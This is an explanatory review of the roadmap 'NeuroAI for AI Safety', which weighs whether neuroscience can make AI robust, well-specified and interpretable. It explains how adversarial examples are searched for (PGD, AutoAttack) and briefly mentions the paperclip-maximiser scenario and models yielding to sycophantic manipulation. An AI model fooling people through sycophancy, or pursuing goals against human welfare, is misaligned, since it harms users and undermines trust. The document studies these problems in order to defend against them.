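# NeuroAI for AI Safety: the case that neuroscience can help align AI

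## What the roadmap proposes and why neuroscience might help

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or understand artificial intelligence, and AI to understand the brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter (2024) that the term hardly appears on Google Scholar before the mid to late 2010s. Most work under that name has aimed to make AI more capable. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, developed largely separately.

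In the 152-page roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) ask which properties of the brain could make AI safer, and what it would take to understand them well enough to copy them. They focus mainly on future agentic systems, meaning AI that acts with partial or full autonomy, and give less attention to present problems such as biased software.

Patrick Mineault and Niccolò Zanichelli worked on the roadmap at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds longevity and neuroscience research. Their coauthors come from universities and research organisations such as the Allen Institute and E11 Bio, which builds tools for mapping brain circuits. They wrote it for neuroscientists who wonder whether their work is relevant to AI safety, and for AI safety funders who wonder whether to fund neuroscience. Some of them work at the kind of organisation that would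 receive this funding, so they could benefit from the large investments they recommend. They acknowledge that many of the ideas "remain speculative".

The first version, from November 2024, assessed seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Zador joined for the April 2025 revision, which added an eighth, the evolutionary curriculum. Many of the proposals had existed only in white papers, blog posts and short talks. For each proposal, the authors explain the idea, consider which risks it would reduce, check whether the necessary data and recording methods exist, and recommend next steps.

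### Safety aims and levels of description

The authors sort safety problems with a framework that DeepMind introduced in 2018. It has three parts.

Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, published in The Transmitter, Mineault illustrates a lack of robustness with a photo of his dog. A network correctly classifies the dog as a chihuahua, but confidently classifies it as a microwave after someone adds carefully chosen noise too faint for a person to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

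Specification means stating what a system should do so that it does what people meant. A common example is a hypothetical AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and does so at the expense of human health and safety.

Assurance means checking that a system works as intended. For example, before anyone relies on a network, an engineer might trace which of its internal units respond to which inputs, much as a neuroscientist does with recorded neurons, to learn how the network reaches its answers.

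The routes also differ in how closely they look at the brain. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" uses three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. When an owl locates a mouse by sound, its task at the computational level is to work out where the sound comes from. At the algorithmic level, its brain compares the times at which the sound reaches each ear. At the implementation level, particular neurons with particular wiring carry out the comparison.

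| Route | What researchers would do | Safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond, find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Learn a model of an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and run it with a virtual body | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from maps of its wiring and recordings of its activity | Simulation |
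| Cognitive architectures | Scale up existing probabilistic models of human thought | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Adjust AI systems with brain data so that they represent the world more as people do | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages that retrace natural evolution | Specification |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer which quantities the brain learns to reduce and which outcomes it treats as rewards | Specification |
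| Neuroscience for interpretability | Examine the inside of AI systems with neuroscientists' methods | Assurance |

"Simulation" in the last column marks routes that would emulate a mind along with whatever makes it safe, and so would be relevant to all three of robustness, specification and assurance.

Loss functions, cognitive architectures and the evolutionary curriculum belong to Marr's computational level. Sensory twins and fine-tuning on brain data belong to the algorithmic level, and biophysical models to the implementation level. Embodied twins fall between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Mineault and colleagues want work at every level. Nobody can tell in advance which details of the brain matter for safety, so working only at the abstract levels might miss them, while simulating everything is probably many years off and would waste a great deal of computing.

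### The argument

Set out as premises, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence.
2. They cope well with unfamiliar situations, and they can cooperate.
3. These traits depend on the architecture of the brain and the rules by which it learns.
4. Researchers can isolate the traits and build them into AI.
5. They can do it in time to matter, and without mainly making AI more capable.

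The claim that only humans have general intelligence is less secure than it was in 2024. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, still defended it in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (October 2026), arguing that artificial systems have yet to match the brain's efficiency and flexibility. But the argument does not really depend on this claim, because humans would still be a working example of a general intelligence with some safety built in even if an AI system came to count as general.

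Mineault points out that larger datasets and more computing power have not eliminated adversarial examples, which affect language models as well as vision models. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the April 2026 report of a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation, Zador, Fellous and colleagues describe leading language models as impressively robust within language. They find brittleness instead in self-driving cars, robots, and medical imaging software that degrades when a hospital uses different scanners. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can handle odd phrasing well and still fail against an attacker who searches for a phrasing that breaks it.

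Mineault and colleagues write that the human capacity for cooperation emerges "in part" from the brain, and they also describe societies that encourage good conduct and discourage harm. Laws, reputations and upbringing help keep people cooperative, as does the fact that no one is vastly more capable than everyone else. An AI system with human-like dispositions but superhuman speed, or a million copies, would face none of these constraints unless people built equivalents.

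### Humans as a model

Mineault and colleagues concede that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Copying an exemplary person (they suggest Gandhi) would raise further questions about identity and values. A copy with small physical errors, or one that met different inputs, might also behave quite unlike the original, since even identical twins can lead very different lives.

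"NeuroAI for AI Safety" proposes copying the robustness of human perception and the human capacity for cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want), while leaving out known human faults.

Whether this can succeed depends on the trait. Robust perception looks separable from traits like tribal loyalty, because a network can learn to recognise images more reliably without acquiring them, and engineers can measure the improvement. Social abilities are a harder case, because theory of mind is as useful for deceiving people as for helping them. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay on how the brain trains itself, attributes social deception in humans to the same inborn attention to faces, voices and behaviour that helps them learn language and social skills. Zador, Fellous and colleagues warn that AI systems that model emotion or social cognition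 could manipulate their users.

Selective copying also requires knowing what to copy. Mineault admits in his essay that many of the relevant parts of cognition are "poorly characterized". Neuroscientists do not know why people resist adversarial examples, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. Approaches that aim to simulate the brain leave the least room for choosing what to copy. A detailed copy of a whole brain would include human vices, unless interpretability tools could find them and steer the system away from them. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" calls that prospect speculative.

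### Speed

A second objection, which the authors accept as fair, is that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI. They measured the gap. A language model sifted 44,000 abstracts from bioRxiv, a repository for biology preprints, and then extracted from the promising papers how many neurons each team had recorded at the same time. Mineault checked the results by hand. After merging them with earlier databases, the authors dropped any paper that recorded fewer neurons than ten earlier ones had, so that the trend follows the leading edge of the field and not the typical laboratory. That left 151 papers. To the recordings made after 1990 they fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

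log(neurons) ≈ *at* + *b*,

where *t* is time and *a* the rate of growth. With natural logarithms the doubling time is ln 2 / *a*. It came to 5.2 years for electrophysiology, which picks up the electrical signals of neurons with electrodes, and 1.6 years for calcium imaging, which films neurons that glow when they are active. For AI compute, the processing power that goes into AI, they cite an estimate of 6 to 10 months.

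At those rates, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once grows about 4-fold in a decade, and the number that imaging can record grows about 76-fold. Over the same period, compute grows about 4,000-fold if it doubles every ten months and about a million-fold if it doubles every six.

More recent figures for AI are mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is towards the slow end of the roadmap's range. But METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice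 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI that helps with the research. Neuroscience may therefore have less time to help than hardware growth alone suggests.

To help with AI safety, neuroscience has to deliver a particular dataset or finding while it can still change how people build AI. It doesn't have to grow as fast as AI, and we can't judge whether it will deliver in time from doubling times alone, since recorded neurons and computer chips are different things. The routes also differ enormously in what they require. Researchers can borrow an analysis method for interpretability without new electrodes, but simulating a brain in detail requires measurements that nobody has yet made.

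Mineault and colleagues reply that the pace of recording depends partly on funding. With enough money and a concerted effort, they believe, electrophysiology could double every two years, a 32-fold gain per decade instead of a fourfold one. There is some precedent in the Allen Institute, which published detailed plans for atlases of the brain and then delivered the data. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), which looks back at forecasts from 2014, contrasts it with the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European effort to simulate the brain. That project removed its leader in 2015 and produced modest results, in part because it relied on computation when many of the tools to measure the necessary details did not exist. Funding seems to produce measurements more reliably than understanding. Even so, the roadmap's list of large projects looks seven years ahead, and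 the Asterisk essay predicts that mapping the brain's training signals would take megaprojects and "more than a few years".

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" also argues that better recording tools would speed up neuroscience and medical neurotechnology even if they did nothing for AI. That is probably true, and it is a good reason for someone to fund them. It is a weaker reason for an AI safety funder, who has to compare neuroscience with other ways of making AI safer.

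A better hope is that advances in AI will speed up neuroscience. Mineault reported in August 2026 that the field has better atlases, tools and models because it could "ride the wave" of advances in AI, although he also described unsteady funding. The roadmap's own literature search is a small example. Neuroscientists are divided over whether large AI models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Faster analysis also does not by itself produce more recordings from living brains, which Mineault and colleagues say are in short supply.

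### Safety or capability

Some people in AI safety worry that an account of how the brain learns or forms motives could help build a more powerful AI system as well as help align one. More people are in a position to use it for capability than for safety, so the harmful use might well come first. They argue that researchers should favour knowledge that reduces risk over knowledge that adds to it, and much of neuroscience could do both. Defenders of the research answer that if advanced AI is going to resemble the brain anyway, safety researchers should study the resemblance before everyone else does. They add that someone who makes a dangerous discovery can work on its safety implications and keep quiet about the rest.

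Mineault and colleagues partly share the worry. They acknowledge that NeuroAI has mostly pursued capability, and they prefer routes that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", though what counts as "drastically" is largely a matter of judgement.

The National Science Foundation workshop shows how hard it is to separate work on AI capabilities from work on AI safety. About seventy researchers and programme managers met in August 2025, and their report is organised around three things AI does badly: acting in the physical world, learning flexibly after deployment, and using energy and data efficiently. The report has only one short paragraph on ethics and safety, yet much of its content overlaps with the roadmap, and Zador is an author of both. The report describes brittleness as a capability gap, while Mineault and colleagues treat robustness as part of safety. The report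 also presents embodied digital twins as a shared platform for closing all three gaps, while the roadmap presents them as a route to safe AI.

Some of this overlap between safety and capability is harmless. A self-driving car that handles strange junctions is both safer and more useful. The workshop report also includes engineering that any safety researcher would welcome, such as robots whose low-level controllers carry formal safety guarantees beneath the parts that learn. An agent that learns continuously from its own experience is more worrying, because it would be more capable at nearly everything, including things its makers never tested. The preference for safety over capability has to be applied to individual projects, since it would not be an accurate description of NeuroAI in general.

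### What AI still takes from neuroscience

The last objection is that AI no longer needs neuroscience. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for investment in NeuroAI. *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), took the paper as a reason to expect brain-like AI. A sceptic replied that the relative importance of insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying", while scaling up simple systems had worked better than almost all doubters expected. The post's author pointed to the paper's 27 signatories, among them Meta's chief AI scientist. The sceptic answered that a view can lose support even while 27 people hold it, and cited a survey of language-processing researchers. About 17% of them thought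 scaling would solve practically any problem, a share the sceptic guessed had been under 5% before 2018. However, 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results of 2030.

Four years later, the evidence on capability favours the sceptic. Duarte, who wants closer ties between the fields, writes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements draws "surprisingly little" on neuroscience. Earlier AI did draw on it, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists examples that include reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, which borrow from the visual cortex. A decade ago, recurrent networks, also inspired by the brain, looked like the way forward for speech and language, but they were then overtaken by the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

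Even neuroscience's past influence on AI is disputed. Zador, Fellous and colleagues trace the transformer's attention mechanism to how the cortex selectively allocates resources, but according to the Asterisk essay, the architecture owes little to the brain. The resemblance is loose, so it is poor evidence that attention in transformers came from neuroscience. The workshop report's example of dopamine, a brain chemical that signals errors in predicted reward, is not much stronger because, according to the report itself, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised the same signal independently. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed such claims and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

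Still, ideas continue to move between the two fields. Duarte's citation analysis for The Transmitter found a real and growing, though narrow, connection. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page rate neuroscience's influence on AI higher. One stresses that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and the other argues that citations may miss ideas carried by people who moved between the fields. David Sussillo is one such person, having spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's interview with him, describes the fields as having diverged. It suggests that AI is likely to help neuroscience in the short term,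 and that neuroscience perhaps still holds insights for AI in the long term. Companies also continue to hire neuroscientists. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* names energy efficiency and interpretability as the areas of AI research that best fit their skills, and interpretability is one of the roadmap's eight routes.

This objection conflicts with the worry about capabilities. If AI developers can no longer use what neuroscientists learn, brain research will not speed up dangerous systems, but it will not make them safer either. The roadmap's case depends on findings that make AI safer but do little to make it more capable. The Asterisk essay suggests looking at the training signals that determine a system's goals. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored these signals.

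## Making AI perception and representations more like the brain's

Two of the roadmap's routes, sensory digital twins and fine-tuning on brain data, deal with how AI systems perceive and represent the world. Their effect on safety is easiest to check in perception, because engineers can attack a network and count its mistakes.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example, such as the chihuahua photo that a network takes for a microwave, is the result of a search. The attacker starts with an image *x* whose correct label is *y*, and looks for the change δ that makes the network's error *L* as large as possible while moving no pixel by more than a small amount ε:

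maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

A common limit on the change to each pixel is 4, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel, make a small change and repeat. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). An attacker without the weights can still submit altered images and adjust them based on the network's outputs.

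*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) explains that a network can seem robust because it gives PGD misleading gradients, even though other attacks would succeed. Researchers therefore test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't need access to the network's weights.

The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network the right answers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strongly defended networks, the best of which classifies 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% under AutoAttack. The defence also takes a lot of computing. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories,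 took about as much computing as GPT-3.5 and still lag behind people.

Mineault and colleagues borrow an explanation of this weakness from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019). A network learns whatever patterns help it predict the label. Some patterns are robust features, which still predict the label when the image changes a little, as the outline of a dog's head might. Others are non-robust features, such as a faint texture that happens to appear with dogs in the training photos. Both kinds predict equally well on data like the training data, but non-robust features are far more numerous. Because standard training rewards only accuracy, the network comes to depend on them. An attacker can then change the faint texture, which people never relied on, without changing the dog's outline.

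If this is right, adversarial examples come from a mismatch between the features that networks and people use. The brain is then a sensible place to look for a remedy, since evolution has had a very long time to select for perception that holds up in the real world. However, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018), whom the roadmap cites, made adversarial images that fool people who have little time to look.

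### Building a sensory digital twin

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes how researchers build a digital twin. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while imaging thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then trained a network to predict how each neuron would respond to any photograph. To compare the network with the living animal, they used it to design new images, showed these to the same mice, and recorded the same neurons.

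A twin has two parts. The core, which all the neurons share, turns an image into a set of features. Each neuron has its own readout, a list of weights that combines those features into a predicted response. During training, an algorithm adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded responses. Many twins also take in the animal's eye position, pupil size or running speed, because these affect how its neurons respond. Researchers test the twin on images they held back from training.

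Mineault and colleagues score twins by the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE). A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and no model of the picture could predict that variation. FEVE is the share of the remaining, predictable variation that the twin captures. They gathered results from ten studies and found that the score rises with recording time *t* along an S-shaped curve:

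FEVE = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The slope *a* sets how quickly FEVE rises with recording time, and *c* shifts the curve. When extended, the curves reach 80% FEVE at about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A single session with current electrodes lasts three to four hours at most, so V4 would require recordings over several days.

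These are best-case figures because almost all the studies used still photographs, and the test images resembled the training images. Where a study reported correlations, "NeuroAI for AI Safety" squared them to approximate FEVE.

### Why the core is the bottleneck

The projections describe how long it takes to model individual neurons. For AI safety the core matters more, because it is the part that might capture how the brain processes images. It is also much harder to learn. A core that lacks the features a neuron depends on limits the score, however long anyone records that neuron. Mineault and colleagues express this by multiplying the neuron's curve by a ceiling *R*²:

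FEVE = *R*² σ(*a* log *t* + *b* log *R*² + *c*)

The term with *b* reflects a further cost, which is that a poor core also slows down the learning of the readout. The ceiling rises along an S-curve of its own, with a slope *a*_core, as researchers collect more data for the core:

*R*² = σ(*a*_core log(*t* × neurons) + *c*_core)

Fitting this model to mouse V1 data from Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues (2021) gave a slope of 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

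The difference is larger than it looks. To raise σ from 0.5 to 0.8, the quantity inside the brackets has to grow by ln 4, or about 1.39. With natural logarithms, the amount of data must therefore grow by a factor of 4^(1/*a*). That is about 3.4 at a slope of 1.13, and about 10,000 at a slope of 0.15. The methods section does not give the base of the logarithm, but a derivation in the roadmap's appendix works only with natural logarithms. For an idealised linear readout with *M* weights, *N* observations and noise variance *s*², it gives

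FEVE ≈ *N* / (*N* + *Ms*²) = σ(ln *N* − ln *M* − ln *s*²)

which has a slope of exactly 1. The fitted readout, at 1.13, behaves much like this textbook case, and the core does not. The factor of 10,000 shows how slowly cores improve, but it is not a forecast, since it extends a curve from one dataset far beyond the data.

No one can record a mouse 10,000 times as long, but the core's curve depends on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, and the neurons can come from different animals. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons in total. They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts of the model to new mice. For drifting striped patterns, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions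 as good as those of a model trained from scratch on more than an hour (76 minutes, according to the roadmap). The reduction was smaller for natural videos, where under 30 minutes matched more than 60. All the training data came from natural videos, so the core also generalized to the striped patterns, a kind of stimulus it had not been trained on.

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) have since trained models on 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The team includes Andreas Tolias and Sophia Sanborn, who also co-wrote the roadmap. Predictions kept improving with more data, but enlarging the models beyond about 80 million parameters hardly helped. The team describes the gains over a model trained on 60,000 neurons from eight mice as modest. We would expect modest gains from a core slope of 0.15, since 38 times as many neurons would raise a ceiling of 0.5 only to about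 0.63.

Macaque twins are less complete. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only neurons whose average responses correlated above 0.4 with the twin's predictions, a modest threshold. In V1, 84% of neurons passed, but in V4 only 52% did. The core of the V4 twin was an existing image classifier that had gone through adversarial training. Only the readouts were fitted to the monkeys' responses, so any robustness in the core came from the adversarial training.

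A good prediction score also doesn't show that a twin works the way the brain does. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared twins of mouse V1 that had different architectures but the same training data. Better predictors tended to have more informative internal representations, yet twins with similar scores could still differ substantially internally. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines the model by Wang and colleagues and calls it only a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. Such differences are a problem for anyone who hopes to find the source of the brain's robustness by studying how a twin works.

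### Whether robustness transfers

Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had simply trained a network to imitate neural recordings at scale and then attacked it. Researchers have instead tried neural data augmentation, in which a network learns to classify images as usual while recorded brain activity also shapes its internal representations. The roadmap tabulates the gains over networks without brain data:

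- Zhe Li and colleagues (2019) used about 8,000 neurons from mouse V1 to train a network called ResNet-18. Its accuracy on noisy greyscale CIFAR-10 images rose by 22.5%. The noise was random, however, which is much easier to withstand than an attack.
- Joel Dapello and colleagues (2022) used 188 neurons from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, to train a network called CORnet-S. Its accuracy under a PGD attack rose by 20.9%. The attack could move each pixel by only about a sixteenth of the common limit.
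- Dapello and another team (2020) put a fixed front end, modelled on 102 macaque V1 neurons, before a network called ResNet50. Its accuracy under strong PGD attacks rose by 37.1%, the largest gain in the table.

The largest gain is now the most doubtful. Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven models with this kind of front end from their study because the models alter or mask the gradients that AutoAttack needs. They suggest earlier tests may have overestimated how robust these models are.

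Among the 118 models that remained, average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Tests of whether a model relies on shape or texture predicted that accuracy much better. The study compared networks that were already trained, so it didn't test what adding brain data to a network's training would do.

It is also unclear why augmentation should work at all, since the animals saw only ordinary images and never adversarial ones. To investigate, Mineault and colleagues replaced the brain with a network they knew was robust. They used MNIST-1D, an artificial task in which each digit is a string of 40 numbers, and gave a small "teacher" network adversarial training. "Student" networks of the same design then learned from the teacher. Some learned only to match its labels, while others also learned to match its internal activity. For the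 second group, the researchers measured how similarly each layer responded to different inputs, and penalised the student where its pattern of similarities differed from the teacher's.

With the smallest dataset, a student network trained only on labels classified 45% of adversarial inputs correctly. Training it to match the teacher's representations raised this to 62%, even though the matching used only ordinary inputs. Matching representations can therefore transfer robustness from one network to another. But adversarial training alone reached 68%, and combining the two added at most one percentage point.

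The authors repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with larger networks. Matching helped again, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added more noise to the teacher's activity, up to 10% of its magnitude. Recordings from real neurons are noisy, so a digital twin could help by replacing them with cleaner predicted responses. Even so, the simulations make the method look more effective than it would be with a real brain, because the student had the same architecture as its teacher and the authors could get the teacher's responses to as many inputs as they liked.

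Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". They point out that most published studies compare brain-trained networks with undefended ones. A developer who cares about safety would want to know whether brain data improves on adversarial training, and judging by the simulations, it barely does. The authors place more hope in working out how brains form robust representations and using that to design new algorithms. This would require recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, and the authors call the shortage of such recordings a bottleneck.

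Later work suggests that robustness and similarity to the brain are partly separate properties. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that models made robust resemble the brain in how they respond to small, targeted changes, while standard models do not. On a broader measure, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that adversarially trained networks diverge from both ordinary networks and the macaque visual cortex.

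Reznik and colleagues tested the link with people, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed (lion versus golden retriever, for example). Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched about half of their choices. This result is partly built into the design, because each choice matches exactly one of the two networks, so the four must average 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore become much harder to attack and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people. Human data may help more with correcting those boundaries than with resisting attacks.

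### Training on human judgements

Engineers can bring a network's categories closer to people's without recording from neurons, because much of the mismatch comes from the training data. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories, 90 of which are breeds of dog, so a network trained on it is unlikely to divide up the world as a person would.

One remedy is to train models on human similarity judgements, collected for example by asking people which two of three pictures are most alike. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher model on such judgements, used it to produce a much larger set of human-like judgements about ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned vision models on those. According to the roadmap, the fine-tuned models learned better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar data. Another approach uses the ClickMe dataset, in which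 people click on the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. Networks that learned to attend to the same parts relied less on brittle fine detail and were more resistant to some adversarial attacks.

### Training on human brain activity

Brain recordings could be useful when people's answers don't reveal how they reached them. For example, a driver who avoids an accident may be unable to explain how, and a model that copies only the driver's movements could learn a shortcut that fails on an unfamiliar road. AI developers already improve mathematical reasoning with process supervision, which rewards a model for the right steps as well as the right answer. Mineault and colleagues propose brain-informed process supervision, in which brain activity supplies information about the steps. They suggest it for moral judgement, social intuition, and hidden states such as intent or duplicity.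 In one version, a language model would predict brain activity as an intermediate step and then base its text on that prediction.

The most developed work concerns speech. Omer Moussa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three families of speech models on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people listening to stories. fMRI measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers feed audio into a trained speech model, average its outputs, and add a layer that converts them into predicted activity for each voxel. They then adjust this layer and much of the original model to reduce the squared error in the predictions. They train a separate model for each listener.

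According to the roadmap, brain-tuning made the models depend less on low-level features of sound and improved their speech recognition. *BrainWavLM* (2025) adds some evidence that the models learn something general about language, not just one listener's quirks. Its fine-tuned model also got better at predicting activity in people and brain regions not used in the fine-tuning, and its final layers represented more meaning and less sound. The title of a later study, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), suggests a similar result.

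None of this is evidence about safety yet. Speech models trained mainly on sound still lack much information about meaning, so brain data may be adding information that text-based language models already have. In the roadmap's one example closer to safety, Austin Meek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on fMRI recorded while people made moral decisions, and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. More recently, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) made a more hopeful claim, linking similarity to the early visual cortex with resistance to sycophantic manipulation in models that handle both images and text. Sycophancy is a safety problem, but it is not obvious why this similarity should protect against it.

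More data would be expensive. Mineault and colleagues estimate that improving on large existing models would take at least tens of hours of high-quality recording from each person, and ideally hundreds. Before anyone pays for that, they say, someone should show that brain data offers something that behaviour cannot, or that it supplies more information for the money. For the second test they compare rates of information:

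| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Speech decoding from implanted electrodes | 13.33 |
| Estimated cap for a wide range of overt behaviours | 10 |
| Text decoding from fMRI | 6.95 |
| Spelling from EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | 1.31 |

Implants exceed the 10-bit benchmark and fMRI comes fairly close, but neither approaches the information rate of speech. One EEG system reached 16.86 bits per second by having people look at flickering symbols, which the authors consider less relevant to training AI. Brain data also costs more to collect, since scanners need special rooms, technicians and coolant. Researchers can collect behavioural data cheaply from thousands of people online.

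Another problem with this comparison is that a speech decoder recovers words a person is trying to say, which a healthy volunteer could simply say aloud. Its bit rate measures how well the device replaces behaviour, not how much the recording contains about motives or reasoning that the person would not or could not report. Brain-informed process supervision needs that information, and even a slow channel could be worth paying for if it carried it. A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on brain recordings and another on as many extra human answers as the same money would buy, then compare their judgement on unfamiliar cases.

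## Inferring the brain's goals and building them into AI

A network trained on human judgements or brain activity copies what people have already learned. NeuroAI for AI Safety also considers copying the brain's loss and reward functions, which guided that learning. Loss functions are the quantities the brain learns to reduce, and reward functions mark some outcomes as better than others.

Mineault and colleagues use a framework from Blake Richards and colleagues (2019), who describe a learning system by its architecture, learning rule and loss function. The best architecture and learning rule depend heavily on the hardware, so what works in living tissue may not work on a chip. Loss functions don't have this problem, so engineers could in principle transfer one directly from a brain to an AI system.

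A goal can also guide an AI in situations where it has no behaviour to copy. A kitchen robot that has only learned to imitate a cook's movements has no example to follow when a pan catches fire. If injuries to people lower its reward, it can at least search for an action that prevents them. A wrong goal is dangerous for the same reason, since a capable system would pursue it in new situations too.

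In the paper clip thought experiment, a human-like reward system might prevent the disaster. Many human drives, such as thirst, are homeostatic, meaning they weaken as a person satisfies them. An AI with such drives would get less reward from each additional paper clip. If it also found other beings' suffering aversive, it would avoid causing suffering on a large scale. Here too, Mineault and colleagues would copy selectively, leaving out aggression and power-seeking. They also suggest that an AI with goals that complement ours might be safer than one that competes with us for the same things.

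### Training networks on candidate tasks

Suppose researchers suspect that part of the visual cortex developed to recognise objects. They train a network to recognise objects, show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, and measure how well the network's internal activity predicts the activity of the animal's neurons. They repeat this with networks trained on other tasks. The task whose network predicts best becomes the leading candidate for what that brain area learned to do.

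This method has been productive for neuroscience. Networks that learn to navigate, for example, develop units like the brain's grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position. But building the brain's loss function into AI requires picking the right one from several that fit, and the method is poor at this. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of people listening to English podcasts. A language model trained to predict the next word predicted their brain responses well, but a model trained to translate German into English did equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains presumably had not learned it by translating German.

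A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let φ₁(*x*) and φ₂(*x*) be the features that two networks compute from an input *x*. Researchers usually predict the neurons' responses with a weighted sum of the features, *W*φ(*x*). Now suppose that the two networks learned the same information in different forms, so that φ₂(*x*) = *A*φ₁(*x*) for some invertible matrix *A*. Then

*W*φ₁(*x*) = (*WA*⁻¹)φ₂(*x*)

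and every prediction available from one network is available from the other. With plain linear regression, no amount of recording would separate them, even if they had learned from completely different loss functions. Real networks are rarely related so exactly, but the more similar their features are, the harder it is to tell their goals apart.

The Brain-Score benchmark ranks models by how well they match brain recordings, which was supposed to help researchers improve them step by step. Mineault and colleagues plotted models' visual scores on nine datasets in order of submission and found that the scores had stayed flat for about six years, while models had quickly reached high scores on many other machine learning benchmarks. Making models bigger improved the match only modestly. Mineault and colleagues also cite evidence that image classifiers have become less brain-like as they have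 become more accurate.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" suggests that the models may be too similar to one another, and that the scores are noisy and may not distinguish well between loss functions. Small changes to the scoring method can change the models' ranking, and the regressions often have far more weights than observations. Its remedies include testing more unusual models and choosing stimuli on which the candidates make different predictions. It also cites work on fruit flies, in which researchers have combined this kind of network with a complete wiring map and experiments that manipulate neurons.

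Better tests would probably narrow the list of candidates. But the method works best for sensory and motor areas, where it could at most produce a loss function for good perception or movement, which would not determine whether an AI system cares about people.

### Working backwards to rewards

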